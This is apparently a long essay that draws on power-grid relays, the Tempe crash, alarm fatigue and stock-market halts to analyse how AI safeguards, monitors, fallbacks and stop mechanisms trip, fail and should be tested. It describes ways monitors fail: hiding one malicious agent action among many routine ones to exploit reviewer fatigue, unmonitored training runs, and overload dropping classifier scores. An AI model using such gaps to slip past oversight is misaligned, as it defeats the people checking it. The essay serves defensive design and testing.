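| Fall back to a weaker model | One request or conversation | Seconds | Classifier score in a restricted field | Software, under the developer's rules | A later request goes to the stronger model |
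| Pause an agent | One task | Seconds to minutes | Dangerous action or repeated blocks | Software first, then the user or operator | Someone approves or changes the task |
| Suspend an account | One customer and its users | Minutes to days | Pattern of violations | The developer's enforcement software or staff | Appeal or identity check |
| Withdraw a model | Every user of that model | Hours to days | Serious bypass, bad behaviour or legal order | Senior managers or a government | Repair, retesting or a lifted order |
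| Halt development | Future models | Days to months | Dangerous capability without adequate safeguards | The company's leadership | New safeguards that meet the standard |

The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind mainly concern the last two rows. The companies revise these documents often, so the version matters.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as it stood in 2025, came closest to a set of stepped zones. If a model needed stronger safeguards than the company had ready, Anthropic could use interim measures such as blocking replies or falling back to a weaker model in one field. If those were not enough, it would replace the model with one below the capability threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approved the interim measures. The policy also required Anthropic to repair newly found bypasses "promptly enough" to prevent a meaningful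 rise in catastrophic risk, but set no time limit after which a wider response would take over.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's leadership makes decisions, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a committee of the board. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development, and OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified what those safeguards must be.

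The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a safety case before the company releases a model that has reached certain capability levels. A safety case is a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and a corporate governance body decides whether it is good enough. This review controls whether a new model enters service, whereas a relay acts on a line already carrying power. For a model already in use, the company needs a separate procedure for deciding how much to stop and how quickly.

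### Capability thresholds as slow tripwires

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has promised to add safeguards or stop. One threshold might be the ability to give substantial help to a person with basic scientific training who wants to make a biological weapon. The threshold acts as a tripwire, but over weeks or months. Its sensor is a set of tests, called evaluations, and people interpret the results.

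Since a model can improve between tests, some frameworks place an early warning below the real threshold. Google DeepMind sets an "alert threshold" meant to show that a model may reach a critical level before the next round of tests. The warning has to come early enough to cover both the gap between tests and the time needed to prepare a response:

warning level ≤ dangerous level − growth between tests − growth while preparing.

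The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, expressed this margin in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase and to keep a sixfold buffer between the warning level and the dangerous level. In the worst case, a model is just below the warning level at one test and almost four times above it at the next. Effective compute can then grow by another factor of 6/4 = 1.5 before reaching the dangerous level. If it grew tenfold a year, the developer would have about two months to respond.

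This is the same calculation as the relay's timing margin, but the inputs are much less certain. Relay engineers can measure how long a breaker takes to open, whereas nobody knows in advance how much effective compute separates a warning from a dangerous ability, or whether testers have found the best way to bring that ability out. If they have not, the tests underestimate the ability, and the buffer may already be gone when the warning arrives.

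Developers have sometimes acted as if a model had crossed one of these tripwires without proof that it had. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Two months later OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology without definitive evidence that it was. Both decisions favoured dependability, which makes sense when the response adds safeguards and the service can continue. A precautionary halt to all development would disrupt far more, so a company will probably demand stronger evidence for it.

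AI companies can change the tripwires they set for themselves. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, dropped an earlier commitment to stop training whenever safeguards fell behind, and made a delay depend partly on whether Anthropic was ahead of its competitors. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and judges that the change does not meaningfully add to the overall risk. Such clauses have a serious argument behind them, since one company's halt may achieve little if others continue, but they give less assurance than a threshold that depends only on the model.

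### Which coordination rules carry over

The preference for the narrowest effective response carries over well to AI systems. If a classifier can stop a dangerous reply, there is no reason to suspend every user of the model. It is less clear which monitor is "nearest the fault", because an attacker can split a harmful project into innocent-looking requests and spread them across several accounts. No single reply then contains the fault, and only a monitor that compares accounts has a chance of finding it. That monitor is the first line of protection in such cases, even though its scope is wide.

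Breaker-failure protection opens more breakers only when a trip signal has gone out and current is still flowing. Requiring both conditions prevents one mistaken signal from causing the wider stop. An operator can apply the same logic to an agent. If the agent normally stops within two seconds of a stop command, the operator could wait five seconds, following the rule of twice the normal time plus a margin, and revoke the agent's passwords and access keys if it is still issuing commands. The operator can rehearse and time this sequence, but whether an abrupt stop is safe depends on the task.

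The rule adopted after 2003 also suggests how to set limits for suspending accounts. At the 4% false positive rate in the earlier example, a toxicologist who sends 50 requests a day would get about two spurious blocks daily. A rule that suspends any account after ten blocks in a month would suspend her on the fifth day, treating heavy legitimate use as an attack much as the zone 3 relays treated heavy load as a fault. To tolerate 150% of her normal use, the limit would have to be about 90 blocks a month. An attacker could then trip the classifier nearly three times a day without being suspended, so verifying her profession or examining the blocked requests would be better than only raising the limit.

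The largest gap in AI coordination is the lack of agreed delays between layers. On a power line, the backup relay detects the same fault as the local relay and waits a set time before tripping. Wider AI responses often depend on reports from researchers, journalists or customers, and the people who receive them have not agreed how long to wait before acting. When a US export order led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, there was no published rule for how long the government should wait for a repair to the classifiers, or which narrower restriction it should try first.

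Waiting is not always right. Let h be the expected harm per hour while a bypass remains open, d the hours allowed for a local repair, q the chance that the repair works in that time, and W the cost of withdrawing the model. Waiting is worthwhile if

h × d < q × W.

With W at 1,000 units, an 80% chance of repair and a limit of 24 hours, the authority should wait if the expected harm, h, is below about 33 units an hour. For a bypass that gives real help with a biological weapon, h could be large enough to justify immediate withdrawal. The developer knows most about h, but it also bears much of W and so has an interest in delay. A useful agreement would therefore specify in advance what evidence the developer must supply, when it must supply it, and how long the repair may take.

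AI developers appear to have no tested equivalent of the coordination between companies on a power grid. After the Iberian blackout, ENTSO-E's panel recommended that grid operators verify generators' protection settings, investigate every unexpected disconnection and hold joint drills. AI developers choose their thresholds separately, but their customers can switch between them within minutes. If one company withdraws a model, its users, including any who were misusing it, may all move at once to a competitor whose monitors have never handled that traffic. Nobody has shown whether those monitors would keep their usual error rates, or whether the competitor would have enough reviewers for the extra alarms.

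## What happens after a trip: safe states and false alarms

A trip helps only if the system it stops ends up in a safe state, meaning one it can stay in without causing serious harm. An open breaker usually leaves a power line in a safe state, but switching off an aircraft's engines in flight is dangerous. Engineers call a system fail-safe if stopping it is safe, and fail-operational if it has to keep working after a fault. Many systems fall in between. A self-driving car that stops in a fast lane is a hazard, so its designers plan a "minimal risk condition" for it to reach before it shuts down, such as being parked on the shoulder.

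A good safe state also lets a designer set a much lower threshold, which makes the monitor more sensitive. In the earlier example, a spurious trip did 1 unit of harm and a failure to trip did 10,000, which gave a threshold of about 0.01%. If each spurious trip does 1,000 units of harm because the system has no safe state, the threshold rises to 1,000/11,000, or about 9%.

### Chat replies, coding agents and hospital models

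Stopping a chat reply with a classifier is close to fail-safe, because the user loses an answer but can rephrase the question or look elsewhere. But a partial answer can be worse than no answer. For example, instructions for dealing with a gas leak might stop before the warning not to touch the light switch. The software should remove a partial reply or clearly mark it as incomplete.

A coding agent partway through a database change may have no safe state when its monitor trips. Suppose the agent is moving a million customer records to a new table, copying each batch and then deleting the originals. If the monitor stops it after 400,000 records, neither table is complete, and programs that read only one of them will miss some customers.

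A database transaction partly solves this problem by grouping changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. After a trip mid-transaction, the database discards the unfinished changes. But a transaction can't recall a sent email, and one that covers a million records may block other users for too long. For a job that large, the agent can instead copy all the records, check the copy and delete the originals last, so that the old table stays usable until the final step. If a trip still leaves something to repair, ordinary software or a person should do it, because an agent that has just done something dangerous could do more damage during the repair.

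A hospital that relies on a model to detect sepsis needs something closer to a fail-operational system, because patients can still develop sepsis after the model stops. The safe state is a substitute that already works, such as a simpler rule based on vital signs or more frequent checks by nurses. Staff also need to know immediately that the model has stopped, or they may take the lack of alarms to mean that no patient has sepsis. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that people who oversee automated systems can lose the skills they need to do so, so the hospital has to practise working without the model. When a developer withdraws a general-purpose model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026, it may not know which customers lack a substitute.

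### The Tempe crash

In March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night and away from any crosswalk. Uber's engineers had built a delay into the car's emergency response because they worried about false alarms. The car was a Volvo controlled by Uber's experimental driving system, with an employee behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

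| Seconds before impact | Speed | Detection | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Radar detects her, as a vehicle | None, since she is not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detects an unknown object | Treats it as stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Classification alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Predicts that it will stay still or follow the next lane |
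| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Treats it as stationary, then as following the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Recognises an emergency and begins a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | Bicycle, still in the car's path | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | | The operator takes the wheel |

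The sensors detected the woman early enough. But each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions and had to predict her path without them. Uber's design also did not account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

Uber added the one-second delay, which it called "action suppression", because a false alarm could make the car perform a needless extreme manoeuvre. The delay applied when avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. During that second, the system checked the hazard again and the operator could take over, but the system did not alert the operator that the delay had begun. After the delay, the car braked if it could still avoid the collision within those limits. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, because Uber had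 not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that removing the delay alone would not have prevented the collision. The car was about 22 metres from the woman when it detected the emergency. If it had started braking immediately, but within the limit on how fast braking could build up, it would have hit her at 30 to 35 mph instead of 39. Uber later quadrupled that limit, which would have reduced the impact speed further, to between 20 and 25 mph.

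The car also had Volvo's own automatic braking, which was inactive whenever Uber's system was driving. This was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and because the brakes had no rule for handling conflicting commands, rather than because of false alarms. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Its braking avoided her in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

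That left the operator to prevent the crash, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. She had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and she looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one a few months earlier, and supervisors rarely reviewed the video from the camera facing the operator. The NTSB attributes her distraction to automation complacency, the tendency to monitor an automated system poorly. This tendency gets worse as the system fails less often.

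Uber had reason to avoid needless hard braking, which can cause rear-end collisions. Other vehicles had already run into the back of its test cars 25 times in about 18 months, although the NTSB does not attribute those crashes to false alarms. Uber's mistake was to reduce spurious trips by relying on a human backup that it neither alerted nor properly supervised.

After the crash, Uber shortened the delay in stages and then removed it, allowed hard braking to lessen an impact, and worked with Volvo to keep the factory braking active. It reported no increase in false alarms, but it was now testing at up to 25 mph instead of 45, so the result may not hold at higher speeds. Uber also improved the detection software. In its simulation of the crash, the new version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time.

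### Alarm fatigue

People who hear many alarms may respond more slowly or stop responding, which hospital researchers call alarm fatigue. *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (Bonafide, Localio and Holmes, 2017) timed nurses' responses at a children's hospital. According to Becker's Hospital Review, only 50 of the 11,745 recorded alarms required action, and the median response took 10.4 minutes. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports a response time of 1.2 minutes when the alarm indicated a lethal heart rhythm. Response times also rose by 15% with each hour of a nurse's shift, which would roughly triple them over eight hours.

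Some of this slowness is a sensible response to alarms that almost never require action, and the nurses still reacted quickly to the most serious ones. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in 396,011 alarms from three Swedish hospitals. Staff confirmed the most severe alarms after a median of 11 seconds and less severe ones after 132 seconds. An extra 100 alarms an hour added less than a second to the first figure and about 21 seconds to the second. This suggests that frequent alarms mainly delay the response to less urgent ones. However, the data didn't show which alarms were false, and confirming an alarm doesn't prove that anyone examined the patient properly.

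Between January 2009 and June 2012, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, received reports of 98 alarm-related injuries, including 80 deaths, according to *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue in intensive care*.

### Why people miss rare dangers

Reviewers also miss more dangers when dangers are rare, even with no alarms to distract them. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe describes an experiment in which volunteers searched X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives. They missed about 20% of the weapons when there were 20 in 40 bags, and about 40% when there were 20 in 1,000 bags.

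In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a Boston screening service. They did this over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a single session, where half the cases were cancers. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in normal work and 12% in the single session.

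*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required more evidence before reporting one, much like a monitor with a higher threshold, but they were not reliably worse at distinguishing targets from harmless items. The average shift in how much evidence they required was large, at 1.8 standard deviations, but smaller studies tended to find bigger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the average. The shift was also larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right, probably because this feedback constantly reminded them how rare targets were.

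The cost rule also requires stronger evidence when danger is rarer, so the shift can be rational. It does harm when a miss is so much worse than a false alarm that the threshold should have stayed low. According to Wolfe, telling people that the task is important doesn't seem to help much. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier project in which researchers tried seven remedies. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms, as lowering a threshold would.

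Haste may explain part of the effect. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) reports that people who get used to answering "nothing there" respond faster and make many avoidable misses. They missed far fewer targets when they could correct their previous answer. Reviewers of AI alerts could similarly benefit from a short period to reverse a decision.

### People who review AI alerts

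In the hypothetical service described earlier, the monitor stops 9 of the 10 harmful exchanges each day, along with about 5,000 harmless ones. If people reviewed every stop and could release it, only about one case in 560 would be dangerous, compared with one in 50 in the harder luggage test. If they released 30% of the dangerous cases, as the radiologists did in normal work, the service's detection rate would fall from 90% to 63%. At the 12% rate from the radiologists' single session, it would fall to 79%. Review would reduce spurious trips but let considerably more harmful exchanges through.

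Approving an agent's actions is also difficult when the request contains too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files. User review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, and in 31, the prompt had not made clear what the command would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows every command in the script to run.

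Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a tiring reviewer of an agent's actions. The reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, but each further review adds 2 percentage points to the chance of missing a dangerous action, up to 80%. The share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 42% when the monitor sent 64% of actions to this reviewer to 57% when it sent every action. An attacker could exploit this fatigue by hiding one malicious action among 50 routine ones. This worked 40% of the time when the monitor sent 88% of routine actions for review, and never when it sent 26%.

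Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it on people, so the simulation can't show how many alerts are too many. The Swedish data suggest that people may handle urgent alarms much better than the simulated reviewer does. But the model explains how adding human review can make a system less safe, and why an operator should measure how its own reviewers' accuracy changes with their workload.

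*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting known errors in an agent's output to check whether reviewers catch them, rotating people between tasks, and ensuring that reviewers don't benefit from approving the output. Planted errors also make cases that require action less rare. If the operator of the hypothetical service added 100 planted cases a day to the 5,009 real stops, about 2% of what reviewers saw would require action, instead of 0.18%.

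### China's stock market halts

People may also change their behaviour because they expect a trip. On January 4, 2016, China introduced automatic halts for its stock markets. A 5% move in the CSI 300 index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move stopped it for the day. CFA Institute's *China’s Circuit Breaker* (2016) reports that the shorter halt began at about 13:13 that day, and that prices plunged again when trading resumed. Shine's *Circuit breaker may have exacerbated market’s plunge* (2016) reports that on January 7 the shorter halt began at 9:42 and the market closed for the day at around 10:00. This left only a few minutes of trading between the two halts. China then suspended the mechanism.

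Critics blamed a "magnet effect", in which traders who fear a halt rush to sell before it starts, pushing the market towards the threshold. With only two percentage points between the thresholds, anyone who still wanted to sell after the first halt had a reason to hurry. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, by Kim, Suardi and Zhao, found that the halts did not calm the market, delayed price adjustment and contributed to volatility. VoxChina's *Daily Price Limits and the Magnet Effect* reports strong evidence of a magnet effect near the daily limits on individual Chinese stocks. In that case, however, large investors' buying accelerated price rises, which differs from panic selling.

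Other researchers found no evidence that the market became more likely to reach the 7% threshold after reaching 5%. They also found that large market swings hurt individual stocks when there was no halt, and concluded that China still needed one. The evidence about the market-wide halts comes from only four trips on two days, when prices were already falling fast, so it is hard to know what would have happened without them.

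A similar rush could occur around an AI service. Customers who expected a developer to withdraw a model might hurry to finish their work, and attackers might make the most of the remaining hours. There appears to be no evidence yet about how large this effect would be, but China's experience suggests leaving a wide gap between the conditions for a short pause and those for a full stop.

### Fallback as users experience it

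Many AI products have responses between allowing a request and refusing it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes three levels of response in OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites. Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks entirely.

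When a classifier trips in Anthropic's apps, the conversation switches from Claude Fable to a version of Claude Opus, according to the company's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. The user receives a notice of the switch, and a label on the answer identifies the model that wrote it. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. Switching back may cause another trip, because the classifiers check the whole conversation, which still contains the original request. They also check files, search results and other material the model reads, so a user can trip them without typing anything suspicious.

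A spurious trip does more harm when the conversation stays on the weaker model afterwards. Suppose a user sends 40 harmless messages in a conversation, and each has a 0.5% chance of tripping the classifier. If the service returned to Fable after every trip, Opus would answer 0.5% of the messages on average. If it stays on Opus and the user never switches back, Opus answers about 10%. Staying on Opus still makes sense when the flagged text would trip the classifier every time, but users need to notice the change and know how to reverse it.

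Users can turn off automatic switching, so that a block pauses the conversation and lets them edit the message or send it to a weaker model. This suits people who would rather rewrite a question than get a weaker answer. Attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning lead to a refusal with no fallback, and Opus has its own safeguards that may also stop the request.

Some spurious trips also cost users money. To disrupt coordinated attacks, Anthropic charges for certain requests that it blocks before the model writes anything, including those its biology classifier stops. It says these categories have the fewest false positives. The charge makes repeated probing more expensive for attackers, but harmless users who trip those classifiers also pay it.

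### The EU's requirement for a stop function

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require a stop function in "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

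Because of that last phrase, a button that cuts off the system but leaves its work in a dangerous condition would arguably not comply. The Act does not define a safe state, so the provider has to work out what it means for each product. Article 14 also does not specify whether the system should ever trip automatically. It requires a way for a person to stop the system, and a manual stop is only as dependable as that person's attention.

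The requirement does not apply yet. It was due to apply to most high-risk systems on August 2, 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on July 27 postponed it, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI used as a safety component in products already covered by EU safety law. A general chatbot or coding agent is not automatically high-risk, so the requirement will mostly affect such models when a company builds them into a high-risk system.

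### Who may restart the system

Restart rules depend on whether the cause of the trip has probably gone away by itself. Utilities often let an overhead line's breaker close again automatically after a short delay, because many faults, such as those caused by lightning, disappear once the current stops. After a fault inside a power transformer, a lockout relay usually keeps the breakers open until someone has inspected the equipment. China's 15-minute halt restarted trading on a timer, whether or not the reason for the selling had passed.

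A chat user can safely restart the chat after a trip, because the classifier checks the next message too. An agent stopped during a database change needs a more careful restart. Someone responsible for the data should find out why the monitor tripped, confirm that the database is consistent, and decide which permissions the agent gets back. That person should not have a deadline that depends on the agent finishing. After withdrawing a model because of a bypass, the developer should test the repair against the original bypass and variations of it, and measure how many harmless requests the repaired safeguard blocks.

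Uber stopped all public-road testing the day after the Tempe crash and restarted in stages nine months later, after internal and external reviews. The cars returned to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh with two people on board. If the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, a camera sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. Any employee could now ask for testing to stop because of a safety concern. An operator could also bring back an agent in stages, letting it first only read files, then change copies, and finally change live data.

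A thorough restart check makes each spurious trip more disruptive. If it takes two days to get an agent running again, staff will hesitate to stop it and will press for a higher threshold. Operators therefore need a quick way to restart after a spurious trip, and someone independent of the delayed work should decide whether the trip was spurious.

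## Testing for both kinds of failure

People usually notice a spurious trip because the power goes out or they don't get an answer. A defect that would prevent a trip, or cause one only under stress, can go unnoticed for years, so operators need deliberate tests to find it.

### Hidden failures

Power engineers call such a defect a hidden failure. *Anatomy of power system blackouts and preventive strategies* describes it as a failed component, wrong setting or wrong connection that stays undetected until another event triggers it. According to *Expose hidden failures to prevent cascading outages*, relays were involved in 75% of the major disturbances that NERC reported from 1984 to 1988, often because of a hidden defect.

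Elizondo de la Garza (2000), in *Hidden Failures in Protection Systems*, describes a disturbance in the western United States that exposed several hidden failures within seconds. On July 2, 1996, a 345-kilovolt line from the Jim Bridger power station in Wyoming sagged too close to a tree. The line's protection cleared the fault in three cycles, but 20 milliseconds later another relay tripped a healthy line from the same station. A timer in that relay had stuck closed. The relay also needed a high current to trip, so the stuck timer had no effect until the fault on the neighbouring line caused one.

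The loss of both lines triggered a scheme that correctly disconnected two generating units, and voltages fell. About two seconds after the first fault, a relay in Oregon tripped a third line. Corrosion under a connector had weakened the voltage signal that normally keeps this relay from tripping, so again a high current was all it took to trip the line. More than two million customers lost power. Technicians had tested the Oregon relay less than four months earlier. Nobody knows whether it was already defective then, but investigators concluded that routine maintenance would not detect that kind of corrosion.

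A hidden failure can also prevent a trip. In April 1988, snow and freezing rain cut Hydro-Québec off from a 3,200-megawatt power station. An automatic scheme should have disconnected some customers to match demand to supply, but a faulty contact in the control centre blocked the signal, and the whole system lost power.

A severe disturbance exposes several hidden failures at once because it calls on many devices in a short time. Suppose 1% of relays have a hidden defect, independently. A fault that calls on 5 relays has about a 0.1% chance of exposing two or more defects. For a disturbance that calls on 200 relays, the chance is about 60%. Each wrongful trip then shifts current onto other lines, which calls on more relays.

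Redundancy makes failures harder to notice. McDonald, Dolezilek and Dolezilek (2020), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, warn that an undetected failure in a protection system's communications can remove its backup. An AI service with two classifiers can similarly lose one without anyone noticing. Parts that ordinary traffic never uses, such as a script that revokes an agent's access keys, are especially likely to break unnoticed.

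### Proof tests

A proof test is a periodic test for defects that normal operation does not reveal. Relay technicians often disconnect the relay from its current transformer and inject a known current directly into the relay. To test the transformer and wiring too, they send a large current through the line's conductor instead. They can also feed the relay the recorded currents and voltages of a real fault, or let the relay open its breaker. Each test has an equivalent for AI monitors, and each leaves some defects undetected.

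| Relay test | Equivalent for an AI monitor | Defects it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inject current into the relay alone | Send labelled text straight to the classifier | Broken wiring, or serving software that cuts off long texts or ignores the score |
| Send current through the line's conductor | Send a harmful request through the public service | Saturation at currents above the test current, or failures on longer and stranger inputs |
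| Replay a recorded fault | Replay a recorded attack | Failures on faults or attacks unlike any on record |
| Open the breaker | Stop a running agent | A relay or classifier that would never have sent the trip signal |

None of these tests detects traffic that never reaches the monitor. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when their outside review began. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) reports that the company now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. An operator can look for such gaps by comparing the number of exchanges or agent runs its systems handled with the number the monitor scored.

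Testing more often does not help with defects that the test cannot reveal. Suppose a device develops hidden defects at a rate λ, a test at intervals of T reveals a share c of them, and the rest remain until the operator replaces the device after L years. The average probability of failure on demand is about

cλT/2 + (1 − c)λL/2.

With 0.02 defects a year, yearly tests that reveal 90% of them, and a 20-year life, this is 0.9% + 2.0% = 2.9%. Monthly tests would reduce it only to about 2.1%, but yearly tests that revealed 99% of defects would reduce it to about 1.2%. For an AI monitor, testing a wider range of cases is similarly likely to help more than repeating the same ones frequently.

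### The 3/n bound

Suppose a monitor misses none of n independent dangerous cases. If its true miss rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

Showing a miss rate below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 cases without a miss. If the monitor misses one case, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the operator needs about 4,700 cases. Conformal risk control needed only 999 for the same limit because it limits the average miss rate over many possible test sets, whereas this bound gives 95% confidence about the one monitor under test.

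The false positive rate is easier to measure. At a true rate of 0.05%, 10,000 harmless exchanges would produce about 5 spurious trips, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.02% to 0.12%. With 100,000 exchanges and 50 trips, the interval narrows to between 0.04% and 0.07%.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies a measured failure rate by the expected number of queries to estimate how many failures a service will have. The paper notes that this assumes independent queries under fixed conditions. Attackers violate that assumption by repeating whatever works.

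### Why variants are not independent cases

A monitor that misses one version of a scenario will probably miss others, so versions of the same scenario are not independent tests. A tester can quickly reach 3,000 cases by asking a language model for 300 versions of each of ten scenarios. The formula for effective votes among correlated models applies here too. If the results for versions of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.5, 300 versions count as about 2 independent cases, and the whole set counts as about 20. A test with no misses then supports an upper bound of about 15% on the miss rate, instead of 0.1%. Three hundred scenarios with ten versions each would also make 3,000 cases, but they would count as about 545 independent cases, for a bound of about 0.55%.

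A test with no misses provides no information about this correlation. The tester has to estimate it from an earlier monitor that missed some cases or, to be cautious, count scenarios instead of versions.

The distinction matters for the alarm that Sandoval and Topcu designed, because its 100 successful test runs covered ten categories of harm, with ten runs each. If the runs were independent, the upper bound on the alarm's failure rate would be about 3%. If the result depended only on the category, there would be only ten independent cases, and the bound would be about 26%.

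### A test programme for an AI monitor

The programme needs both harmless and harmful cases under each condition. A monitor that trips on every long prompt would get a perfect score on a test made up only of long attacks.

| Test | Procedure | Result to record |
|---|---|---|
| Representative harmless traffic | Score a random sample of recent exchanges | False positive rate |
| Harmless but unusual traffic | Score toxicology questions, security work, less common languages and similar material | False positive rate for each group |
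| Known harmful cases | Use many scenarios, including attacks that testers design for this monitor | Miss rate for each type of attack |
| Cases beyond the training range | Vary the length, language and format of matched harmful and harmless cases | Both error rates at each step |
| Overload and missing scores | Send far more traffic than normal, delay the classifier and return empty scores | Share of cases without a score, and what the system does with them |
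| Actuator | Trip the monitor deliberately during a reply and during an agent's task | Time to stop, and what happens before the stop |

A tester could check the effect of input length, for example, by padding one harmful and one harmless request to 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 tokens, with the request at the beginning, middle or end. Each pair gives 24 cases, which count as versions of one scenario. If harmful and harmless requests get similar scores beyond some length, the operator needs a separate rule for longer inputs.

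The overload test should include attacks as well as everyday prompts because, as Leong found with o3, a tight token limit can eliminate the scores for attacks before those for everyday prompts. The tester should also switch the classifier off and check whether the service blocks everything, lets everything through or sends cases to another monitor.

How quickly the actuator stops the system matters as much as whether it does. If a service displays 50 tokens a second and takes two seconds to stop after the classifier trips, the user receives about 100 more tokens, which may include the most dangerous step. With an agent, the tester should check whether commands the agent issued before the stop keep running afterward.

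The operator should repeat the relevant tests whenever the model, classifier, threshold or serving software changes. A simple check of the complete chain can run much more often. If a software fault disables the monitor at a random time, the monitor stays down for about two weeks on average before a monthly check finds the fault. Automatically sending a harmful test request every ten minutes would reduce that to about five minutes.

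### Shadow deployment

In a shadow deployment, a new monitor scores live traffic, and the operator records its verdicts without acting on them. This lets the operator measure the monitor's trip rate before spurious trips can affect users. Cunningham and colleagues measured the refusal rate of their final system this way.

The share of traffic a monitor flags includes real dangers, so it is not exactly the false positive rate. The difference is negligible if one exchange in a million is harmful. Where attacks are common, people have to label a sample of the flagged cases.

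Misses are harder to measure in a shadow deployment because nobody labels most of the traffic that the monitor clears. A team can find some of them by running the old monitor at the same time and reviewing cases where the two disagree. If they disagree on 0.02% of ten million exchanges a day, that gives 2,000 cases, of which the team could label a random 200. This would show whether the new monitor catches dangers that the old one misses, but it would not reveal dangers that both miss.

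A shadow deployment also doesn't test the actuator or show how attackers would respond to new blocks. The operator can next let the new monitor act on 1% of traffic and compare complaints, repeated requests and successful stops with those in the other 99%.

### Seeded test cases

Seeded test cases are planted examples like those described earlier for reviewers of AI alerts. Airports have long used them to test the security officers who examine X-ray images of baggage. Threat image projection software adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. When an officer reports a threat, the software immediately shows whether it added one. If it didn't, staff inspect the bag.

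Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million projections shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Officers who detected more projections also did better in the covert tests. Their odds of finding a real item were nearly 50% higher for each standard deviation increase in their projection detection rate. The analysis also accounted for many officers taking several covert tests, as an AI test should account for several versions of one scenario.

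When the average detection rate was below 90%, about 100 projections per officer were enough for 70% of the variation in scores to reflect real differences between officers. By the last half-year, reaching 70% took 189 projections per officer, because detection rates had risen and officers' scores differed less. The officers may have become more skilled or learned to recognise the stored images. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing easy images as the average approaches 90%.

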